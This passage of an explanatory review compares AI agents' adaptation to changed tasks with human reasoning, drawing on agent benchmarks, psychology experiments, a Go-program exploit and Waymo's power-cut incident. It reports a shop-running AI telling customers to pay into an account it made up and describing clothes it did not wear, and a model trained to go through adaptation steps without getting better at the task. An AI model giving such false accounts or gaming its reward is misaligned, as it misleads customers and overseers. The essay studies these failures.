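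Singh and colleagues conclude that adaptation depends on diagnosing a recognised change and forming a new strategy. This conclusion fits Grok-4.20 better than GPT-5.5, which nearly always revised its strategy once it had recognised a change. Most of GPT-5.5's failures must therefore have come from the fifth of runs in which it never recognised one. In one failed run, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service, and a setting in the altered environment stopped the finished program from starting. GPT-5.5 checked that the program file existed but never launched the program, so it never saw the error.

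The comparison isn't quite fair to Grok-4.20, which ran with its reasoning mode off while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. But DeepSeek V4 Flash also ran without reasoning and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on these changed tasks. GPT-5.5 judged the stages based on what each agent wrote and did, so an agent that wrote little could have diagnosed a problem without leaving evidence.

### Evidence that agents pass over

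An error message stops an agent, but agents often carry on past useful evidence. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. The agents saw the file in about 80% of runs, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs such as managing email and calendars, they added a command whose description promised the complete solution to the task. GPT-OSS-120B saw that description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

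An agent might have left the solution alone because it suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing each solution they didn't use. It found no case in which GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap, and fewer than 5% in which they preferred their own approach. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, so this check isn't conclusive. But an agent is unlikely to avoid a README because opening it might be cheating, and GPT-OSS-120B was no more likely to open the file when it was named README.md.

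The agents could use the solutions when something drew attention to them. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37% of runs. Inserting a message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything it had seen might be relevant, raised the figure to 53%. On a test of repairing real software, however, giving GPT-OSS-120B a special file editor reduced its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%, perhaps because it went straight to editing. An instruction to investigate every file also raised its score on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench from 40% to 44.5%, so ignoring evidence hurts performance on normal work too.

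*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues that today's agents vary their outputs at random rather than explore out of curiosity. It says they should instead improve a model of their surroundings and use it to choose what to try. Randomness didn't help here, since changing it made almost no difference to how often GPT-OSS-120B used the solutions. But the best harnesses for the ARC-AGI-3 games already make an agent build and correct such a model, so the criticism applies more to common ways of running agents than to what the models can do.

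Agents also ignore the results of experiments they chose to run. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains. In one domain, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a simulated sample by adding chemicals, watching for colours and solids, and holding drops in a flame. The sample was small, so a wasted test left less for the next one.

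Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in a selection of the runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that 619 runs were labelled. The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these runs and made a claim it never tested in 53%. In 26%, it revised a belief because a result contradicted that belief. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear.

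"Refuses" is too strong, since agents revised their beliefs in 26% of runs. That figure is also hard to interpret, because it covers all runs, not just those in which a result contradicted a belief, and an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks with a known procedure (82%), where missing a result may do little harm. The 60% rate in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying. The models are also fairly old, since the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

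Ríos-García and colleagues attribute agents' failures to the models rather than the harness. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple harnesses, which differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool requests. Changing what the harness kept in memory shifted scores on ARC-AGI-3 by tens of points, so the 1.5% figure doesn't show that harnesses matter little in general.

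Two later projects had some success with harnesses that make an agent keep track of its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work proposed and tested hypotheses, but never stated a belief and updated it. Under a protocol that required this step, agents revised their beliefs both upward and downward. *EvoSCM* (2026) gives an agent an explicit model of causes and effects to revise as results come in, and reports that this agent gave better explanations and predictions than other agents in physics, chemistry and biology tasks. Neither paper shows that agents would track their beliefs this way without a harness.

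### Changes in the middle of a task

Singh and colleagues made all their changes before the agent started. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), information changes after the agent has read it. In one task, the agent must book a clinic appointment at a suitable location. It looks up where a session will take place, and the session then moves without any announcement. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed all 16 attempts, but succeeded in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

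A person who had just looked up the address might not check it again either, so the zero result is weak evidence about reasoning. A third condition, in which the confirmation page reminded the agent to verify the details and linked to the original record, is more informative. Opus 5 still succeeded in only 2 of 16 attempts.

Opus 5 did much better in a second task, approving insurance claims. The correct payment is

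approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current policy limit)

If a customer claims $1,200 with a $200 deductible, and the limit drops from $900 to $700 after the agent has read the policy, the right answer changes from $900 to $700. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and was right in all ten attempts. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten attempts, and in nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy. Kadu and colleagues warn that Sonnet 5's improvement is no longer statistically significant once they correct for all the tests they ran. Opus 5 handled a silent change in this program but missed one in the clinic task, so its failure there can't be a general inability to check for changes.

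In the grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published in February 2026, hidden rules change repeatedly. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and up to a fifth of the cells it sees may be shown incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of games on the smallest board and 38% on the largest, while GPT-5.2 won 48% and 26%. Qwen3, running without reasoning, won one game in 150.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking of the models changed from board to board. With 50 games per board, though, a player that wins half the time has a standard error of

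√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points

so many of the changes in ranking could be chance. They also found that some disruptions seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it to another cell every ten steps. That result comes from five games, and a player with even odds would win at least four out of five about 19% of the time. Luck also limits how well anyone could do. By default, the board has two ordinary key fragments and the player needs three. The third may have to come from a special tile that produces one at best half the time, so even a perfect player would probably lose some games.

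*AdaExploreBench* (October 2026) tested newer models. Removing unannounced rule changes raised scores by 6.2% on average, and by 14.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Sol did almost as well with changing rules as with fixed ones. The weakest models also gained little from fixed rules, because they couldn't learn the rules even when these stayed the same. When the researchers supplied enough evidence about the rules, six of the seven models improved, four of them by more than 15 points. Like the disclosure results, this suggests that agents are better at using evidence than at looking for it.

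Better record-keeping may also help agents adapt when rules change. *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* found that some models could relearn a game after its rules changed if they were regularly prompted to summarise what they had seen.

### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training the small model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning would help. Training on ordinary tasks raised its success rate on original Endless Terminals tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%. The adaptation gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points, as sceptics would expect.

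When half the practice tasks had changed environments, success on changed tasks rose to 27.6%, and success on original tasks stayed about the same. Success on changed tasks reached 29.5% when the model practised on the original and changed versions of the same tasks. The researchers then had the model label each command with its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, during training. This raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%, more than three times the figure for ordinary training.

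None of the test tasks appeared in training, so the model had learned something more general than a list of fixes. But the same pipeline produced the changes in both the training and test tasks, and the gains elsewhere were small. Training on pairs of original and altered tasks raised success on altered TB-Lite tasks from 2.7% to 5.0%. These gains fit the sceptics' reply that such practice only makes more situations familiar.

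Rewarding a model directly for the steps of adaptation taught it to go through those steps without getting better at the task. When Singh and colleagues gave extra reward for recovering from errors and checking the result, the share of runs in which the model checked the result after its last change rose from 49% to 87%, but success on changed tasks stayed about the same. When they rewarded trying new fixes after a failure, the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and success fell to 25.1%.

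Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned a model on example runs in three ways, one of which removed files partway through a run and later put them back, but none made the model more likely to use the solutions it came across. They suggest that example runs teach the wrong habit because the expert's plan works and nothing in the environment goes against it. Reinforcement learning may have worked better in the other study because it let the model's own plans fail, though the two studies also measured different things.

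### The missing human comparison

Singh and colleagues didn't test any people, so their adaptation gaps can't establish the failure premise on their own. GPT-5.5 lost 22.5 points on Endless Terminals, but nobody knows how many points experienced system administrators would lose on the same tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues write that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task "as a human practitioner would", but they don't give results for human practitioners either. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), also critical of these agents, acknowledges that people don't question their own hypotheses without training.

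To test people fairly, researchers would have to watch them do the original tasks, find out what they relied on and break that. Giving them the same 345 changed tasks wouldn't be enough. Singh and colleagues chose each change because it defeated a plan that GPT-5.5 had used, so a person who would never have used the nohup command wouldn't notice that it was broken and would look very adaptable. Researchers would also have to choose between experts and beginners, and decide whether people could search the web.

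The size of the gap also depends on which changes the test includes. Singh and colleagues deliberately mixed changes that weaker models found easy, moderate and hard, so the average loss of 30.7 points doesn't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, where most directories stay writable.

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026. Its successors did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so newer models may well have smaller adaptation gaps. GPT-6 Sol's steady scores under changing rules also suggest this. But Opus 5 missed clinic appointments, so some kinds of change may still be hard.

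## How people reason and respond to surprises

Nobody has given Singh and colleagues' altered tasks to system administrators, but psychologists have long studied what people do when a familiar rule appears in an unfamiliar form or a practised method stops working. Their results are relevant to the premise that people reason by abstract rules and models of the world, and so cope with situations unlike any they have met.

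### Letters, numbers and beer

Peter Wason, a British psychologist, devised a card puzzle in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to work out which cards someone must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

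Few people get this right. In four experiments that Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled in 1970, only 5 of 128 people chose the correct pair. The most common choice was the equivalent of E and 4.

In *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task* (1982), Richard Griggs and James Cox gave 40 students in Florida an abstract version of the task and a version about drinking. In the second, the students imagined they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, and the ages 22 and 16. The officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which correspond to the E and the 7. Of the 40 students, 29 solved this version and none solved the abstract one.

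Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that a problem's subject affects how accurately people solve it even when its logical structure stays the same. Someone who applied the rule regardless of subject would do equally well on both versions. The students therefore failed to show generality, one of the usual marks of reasoning, even on a rule with a single "if".

Griggs and Cox thought the drinking version worked because it reminded students of a law they knew and of people who broke it. An everyday rule about travel hadn't helped in the same series of experiments. But memory can't be the whole explanation. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tried a rule with no familiar content: to take action A, a person must first satisfy precondition P. About 61% of people solved it, compared with 19% for an ordinary card version. People seem to have a template for permissions that works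 with any action and condition, but they don't apply it to the card rule about vowels and even numbers.

Some of the improvement may come from a slight difference between the two tasks. The police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while Wason's subjects had to find out whether the rule was true.

### Learning the long way round

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments on how a successful method can stop people from seeing a better one. Each problem gives the sizes of three jars, A, B and C, and an amount of water to measure out. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

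127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several water-jar problems that require the method B − A − 2C, people get one that doesn't. *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mental rigidity, lists a problem in which jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 and the target is 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. In *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Shulman (1951) cites a group of college freshmen in Luchins' research who used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two such problems.

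In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) varied how much 81 students practised. The students then attempted two problems that either the practised method or a shorter one could solve, followed by one that only the shorter method could solve.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both | Solved the problem that needed it |
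|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups that practised had about 12 students each on average, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall decline is clear.

Using the long method when it works can be sensible. Shulman pointed out that a practised person can apply it in seconds and would probably take longer to look for a shorter one. That reasoning doesn't apply to the problems in the last column, where the long method gives the wrong amount. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, for example, it gives 9, while 14 − 8 gives 6. Nearly everyone who hadn't practised found the short method, but more than half of those who had practised 40 times did not.

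This is close to what Singh and colleagues did to agents. The students with the most practice solved 98% of their practice problems, but 43% of them solved the changed one, so their adaptation gap was 55 points. GPT-5.5's gap on one collection of command-line tasks was 22.5 points. These gaps can't be used to rank people against models, because the tasks differ and the students had been told to work quickly. The students also wrote their answers on a sheet, so they had no error message to stop them. But the experiment shows that adults don't reliably drop a method when it fails, even when the alternative is a single subtraction. Practice on ordinary tasks also widened the adaptation gap of Qwen3-8B, a small model.

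### Overlooking a gorilla

People can't reason about a surprise they haven't noticed. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a short film of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for about five seconds. Of the 192 viewers, 46% didn't notice. The gorilla was black, and people counting the black team's passes noticed it more often than people counting the white team's.

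Experts can also miss things they don't expect. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, had 24 radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were much better than untrained people at finding nodules, but their training helped only with what they were looking for.

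Agents made a mistake that looks similar to the radiologists' when they displayed a file containing the complete solution to their task and carried on without opening it. But the file would have finished the agents' job, whereas the gorilla had no bearing on whether a patient had nodules, so the radiologists could ignore it without doing their task any worse. A better human comparison would be a study that hid something useful in the scan.

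### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders about difficult fires to learn how some people deal with surprises so well. The commanders had an average of 23 years' experience. Usually a commander recognised the type of situation, and an action came to mind with it. The researchers had expected commanders to weigh options against each other, but found this in fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions they identified.

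Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. For example, a commander who sees smoke coming from the basement of an old apartment building knows from earlier fires where the flames will spread and what usually stops them. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the first plan that comes to mind. If the imagined plan goes wrong, the commander changes it or imagines the next one, and acts on the first that seems to work.

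In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a rescue team that found a woman dangling from the supports of a road sign. The leader imagined lifting her in one kind of harness and saw that it would bend her back dangerously. He rejected a second type for a similar reason. Then he thought of a ladder belt, a strap that firefighters wear on ladders, and imagined sliding it under her and buckling it. That seemed to work, so he tried it. The woman was thinner than a firefighter and slipped through the belt, but a colleague on a ladder below caught her. The leader had used a mental model of the situation to plan, but the model didn't include her size.

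Experts can also recognize that something is wrong before they know what it is. Another of Klein's commanders led a crew against what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had less effect than expected, and the room was too hot and quiet for a small fire. He ordered everyone out without being able to say why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. Opus 4.8 needed outside software to do something comparable in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where its harness stopped a plan as soon as a prediction failed.

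The commanders' reports support part of the premise about humans, since imagining an action before taking it requires a model of the world. But they suggest a different reason why experts cope. Most of the fires resembled earlier ones, so an unusual fire stood out. The reports also come from interviews, in which people may explain their decisions more neatly than they did at the time.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only where the environment has stable regularities and the expert has had a good chance to learn them. This is similar to the sceptics' limit premise, applied to people.

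### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, according to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigators, the BEA. The plane was still flying normally. The crew needed to keep its angle and engine power steady for about a minute, until the airspeed readings recovered.

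Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up, even while a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

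In the terms Singh and colleagues use for agents, the crew recognised the change but never correctly diagnosed the resulting stall. The two co-pilots noticed within seconds that they had lost the speed readings. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. According to the BEA, none of the three understood that the plane was stalling. The investigators thought the pilot flying might have believed it was going too fast.

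The instruments made the diagnosis harder. When speed readings were very low, the plane's computers rejected them and silenced the stall warning. So the warning stopped when the plane was deep in the stall, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so pilots don't usually fail in this situation. Still, the accident shows that people can't always reason their way through unexpected situations. The crew knew what a stall was and how to get out of one, but could not apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar combination of signals.

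### Everyday questions about cause and effect

Card puzzles and jets are unusual, so people might still use proper models of the world in ordinary life. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this in the study that led them to describe reasoning as pattern matching. They gave 142 people and 46 language models 433 short fill-in-the-blank questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, a bowl of soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the table instead.

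People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when an action changed an object's state (92%) than when it left the object unchanged (79%). Many said the soup on the table would get warmer. They also did slightly better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was nearby, such as a painting (58%), though the geometry is identical.

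The models tended to do worse on the questions that people found hard. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-12B, the closest match, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across question types. In a further set of questions, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this of stew.

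People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so carelessness can't explain all of them. This result comes from a second group, whose size the paper gives as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Getting a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by 3.84. People also wrote justifications for their mistakes. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because if only wrong answers led to a repeat, it isn't clear what the odds were compared with.

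Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the human-like answers in the models' separate units of attention, called heads. For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the relation, such as North to South, and therefore the right answer. Three others changed only the content, such as a painting to a mountain, and should not have changed the answer. Replacing a head's output on the original question with its output on each variant showed whether that head responded more to the relation or to the content.

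Finally, when they switched off Gemma's most content-sensitive heads, its answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Removing the heads that tracked relations made less difference than removing heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models, and losing the content-sensitive heads also hurt accuracy more. Content therefore contributed to the models' correct answers as well as their mistakes.

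This is good evidence about why Gemma answers as people do, but weaker evidence about people, because the experiment didn't switch off any part of a human brain, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Gemma also got only 61% of the questions right.

The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, mainly by avoiding mistakes that people make. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the internals of either model, but they suggest that both may have learned to form better abstractions for the task. If so, their findings about Gemma may not apply to the strongest models. Both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 are also now old. Still, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought for questions that people found hard, so it may have had the same difficulties and worked through them. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*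 (2026) also found that longer reasoning moved models closer to human strategies, so greater accuracy doesn't always make models less like people.

Quick answers in an online study also don't show what people can do when they think carefully. Each participant answered 55 questions with a key press, and the researchers excluded only people who failed attention checks or averaged less than a second per answer. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Someone who hears that there is stew on the table and that Ali has turned on the stove will naturally assume that Ali is about to heat the stew.

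The study is evidence against the assumption that people always consult an abstract model of the world when they judge what will happen next. They can, but on questions like these they often don't.

### Where people have had the advantage

People can learn a new rule from very few examples. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, taught 25 people a small invented language with 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, for instance, and "dax fep" meant three of them. The participants then interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time. GPT-4 did worse, but a small network trained on many such languages did about as well as the people. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reports that young children could work out what made a new machine light up, but the language models of the time, which are now several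 generations out of date, struggled.

The human advantage holds up better when the comparison includes everything a learner has heard or read. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Large models train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing and touching things, and they inherit brains shaped by evolution. But Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, so the difference in the amount of language matters even when a model and a person get the same score.

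Exploration used to be another clear advantage. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, tested it with a simulated machine that certain objects switch on. There were four objects, and people could put any combination of them on the machine. Under an OR rule, any one of the special objects was enough, while under an AND rule the machine needed all of them. Each of the four objects might be special or not, and there were two possible rules, so the number of hypotheses was

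2⁴ × 2 = 32

A test has two outcomes, on or off, so at best it halves the possibilities, and even an ideal experimenter would need about five tests.

Earlier studies had found adults poor at inferring AND rules, sometimes worse than preschool children, but those adults had only watched demonstrations. When adults could choose their own tests, 34 of 51 worked out both the objects and the AND rule, and 48 of 51 succeeded with the OR rule. Seeing the results of their own tests was important. In another group, who proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, only 12% identified the right objects under the AND rule, compared with 45% of people who simply watched.

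OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than the adults, solving 22 of 24 AND problems and all 24 OR problems. It averaged about 10 tests on the AND problems it solved, compared with about 11 for successful adults. The weaker models did much worse than people, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 10 of the AND problems. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models trailed the "top" human explorers, who needed 8.5 tests. But these were six people for each rule, chosen because they had got everything right, so their perfect accuracy was guaranteed. The average adult already had no advantage over the best model, and GPT-5 has since had several successors. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, people were similarly far ahead of models in spring 2026 but behind them by autumn.

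A third claimed advantage, that people switch strategies more readily, has not held up. The claim comes from the first version of a study that compared what people said while solving problems with what models wrote. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* reported that people moved flexibly between approaches while models kept working forward step by step. The first version had only 54 human recordings. The revised version, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), has 1,346 human recordings and 450 model traces on the same 30 problems. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, models now score higher than people both on choosing a strategy (0.84 against 0.66) and on going back to correct an earlier step (0.30 against 0.22).

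People and models still differ in how they keep track of their own reasoning. On problems with no clear procedure, such as a dispute with several defensible answers, people commented on their goals and the limits of their knowledge slightly more than on well-defined problems. They checked their progress about as often. Models did all of this less than they did on well-defined problems. Li and colleagues connect this drop with training that rewards answers a program can check, which the problems without a clear procedure lack.

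These results also have weaknesses, because speech leaves out steps that a written trace includes and GPT-4.1 did the labelling. The models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and well behind the best of 2026, so the difference may not hold for current systems.

It was also easier to tell when people's reasoning was going wrong than when the models' was. People's failed attempts were much less coherent than their successful ones (1.02 against 1.81 on the same scale), and some people remarked that they weren't good at this type of problem. The models' reasoning was almost as coherent when their answers were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of only 0.18.

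## How the failures of learned systems differ from human failures

People often show signs that their reasoning has gone wrong, but models often don't. Sceptics tend to confuse this kind of difference, in how people and models fail, with a difference in how often they fail. Suppose a person and an agent attempt the same 1,000 tasks and each fails 50. If they fail the same 50, either could replace the other. If their failures are unrelated, they will share only two or three (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5), and the agent will fail about 47 tasks that the person completed.

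Those 47 tasks fit the failure premise, that agents fail under changes that would not trouble a person. But the person also failed about 47 tasks that the agent handled without trouble, so the premise can be true of an agent that copes at least as well as people overall. Sceptics who infer from the premise that agents don't reason need to explain why the agent's odd failures are stronger evidence against reasoning than the person's.

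The best-documented odd failures come from a Go program and a fleet of driverless taxis. Both learned by training, as language models do, but neither is a language-model agent, so their failures apply to such agents only by analogy.

### A ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have played better than any person since about 2017. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps before each move. One of the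 researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Human players easily see the danger once somebody points it out, but retraining KataGo did not remove the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that contained such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker, which had won 97% of its games against an earlier version. After Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker a little further, it beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games and, with more training, the May 2024 version in 56%. Another attacker found an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones for nothing.

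For the second repair, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker. The final version usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games. More search made KataGo harder to beat. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which has a different design, and ring attacks also beat this version.

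These results stop in May 2024, and the repairs did make the attacks less reliable. But the new rings differed little from the old ones, which bears on the limit premise. They varied in size, place and the stones inside them, and a person can defend against one about as easily as another. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on and still lost to variations, so on this one feature its success did depend on close resemblance to its training. However, KataGo also plays extremely well in countless positions it has never encountered, so the premise describes one weakness rather than its ability as a whole.

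People fall for traps too, in chess openings for example, but a player who has had a trap explained usually avoids it and similar ones. The comparison is unfair to KataGo in one respect, because the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the program and could look up how that copy would reply to any move. Nobody can play an unchanging Go master millions of times, so nobody knows what weaknesses such a search would find in a person. Visual illusions suggest that it would find some, since people who know that two lines are equally long still see one as longer.

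### Dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described Waymo's driverless taxis stopping mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in the story, one car was "not able to detect traffic lights".

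Waymo gave a different explanation. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before crossing, and IoT Insider reports that these requests go to human support staff. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

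A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars send 15 a minute, each gets a reply almost at once. If they send 25, then after an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line faces a delay of 15 minutes. Waymo gives no figures for the requests or the delays, and it has an interest in how people see the incident. If its account is right, the cars mostly applied the correct rule, and the failure was in an arrangement that the company had set up when its fleet was smaller and that had worked during smaller power cuts.

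Waymo responded by changing its emergency procedures and updating its software to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. These changes prepare the fleet for another power cut, but they don't show how the cars would handle an event that the company hasn't thought of.

Human drivers also cause jams when traffic lights lose power. Waymo blames the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut, and police had to direct traffic. But unlike Waymo's cars, human drivers who hesitate don't all wait in the same queue for help.

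Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in a study by Waymo's own researchers, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, though the second figure has a wide margin of error because serious crashes are rare. The data end in January 2025, before the power cut, and crash data wouldn't include cars that only stopped with their lights flashing. On this evidence, the cars injure pedestrians and have serious crashes less often than human drivers do, but they have also failed in a way that hardly any human driver would.

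### Uneven ability

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model's ability "jagged" when it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the word to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, a business professor. She gives the example of an AI model that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When they asked for tungsten cubes, it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. It also told someone that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Human shopkeepers also misprice things, but they know which bank account is theirs and what clothes they own.

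That shop is an old example by the standards of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November and subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rates for August to mid-October were 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

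A gap of 54 points is large, but it is weak evidence that agents are uneven in a way that people are not. Watching for faults and writing fast, dependable code are different jobs, and an engineer who is good at one may be poor at the other. OpenAI also gives no human rates for the two jobs. Task length may explain part of the gap, since agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The researchers choose what to delegate, and they may give agents easy monitoring tasks and hard coding tasks.

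A new version of a model can improve overall but get worse at one skill. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 3 points lower on its index for coding agents. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) attributes the loss to a 14-point drop on one question-answering test, where the new version more often leaves out key facts. People lose skills they don't practise, but an engineer who improves at most things over a few months doesn't usually become much worse at one part of the same job. Retraining a model adjusts the parameters that all its skills depend on, so improving one skill can weaken another.

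Some weaknesses don't appear in success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". An agent can complete an assigned experiment that a better researcher would have questioned before running.

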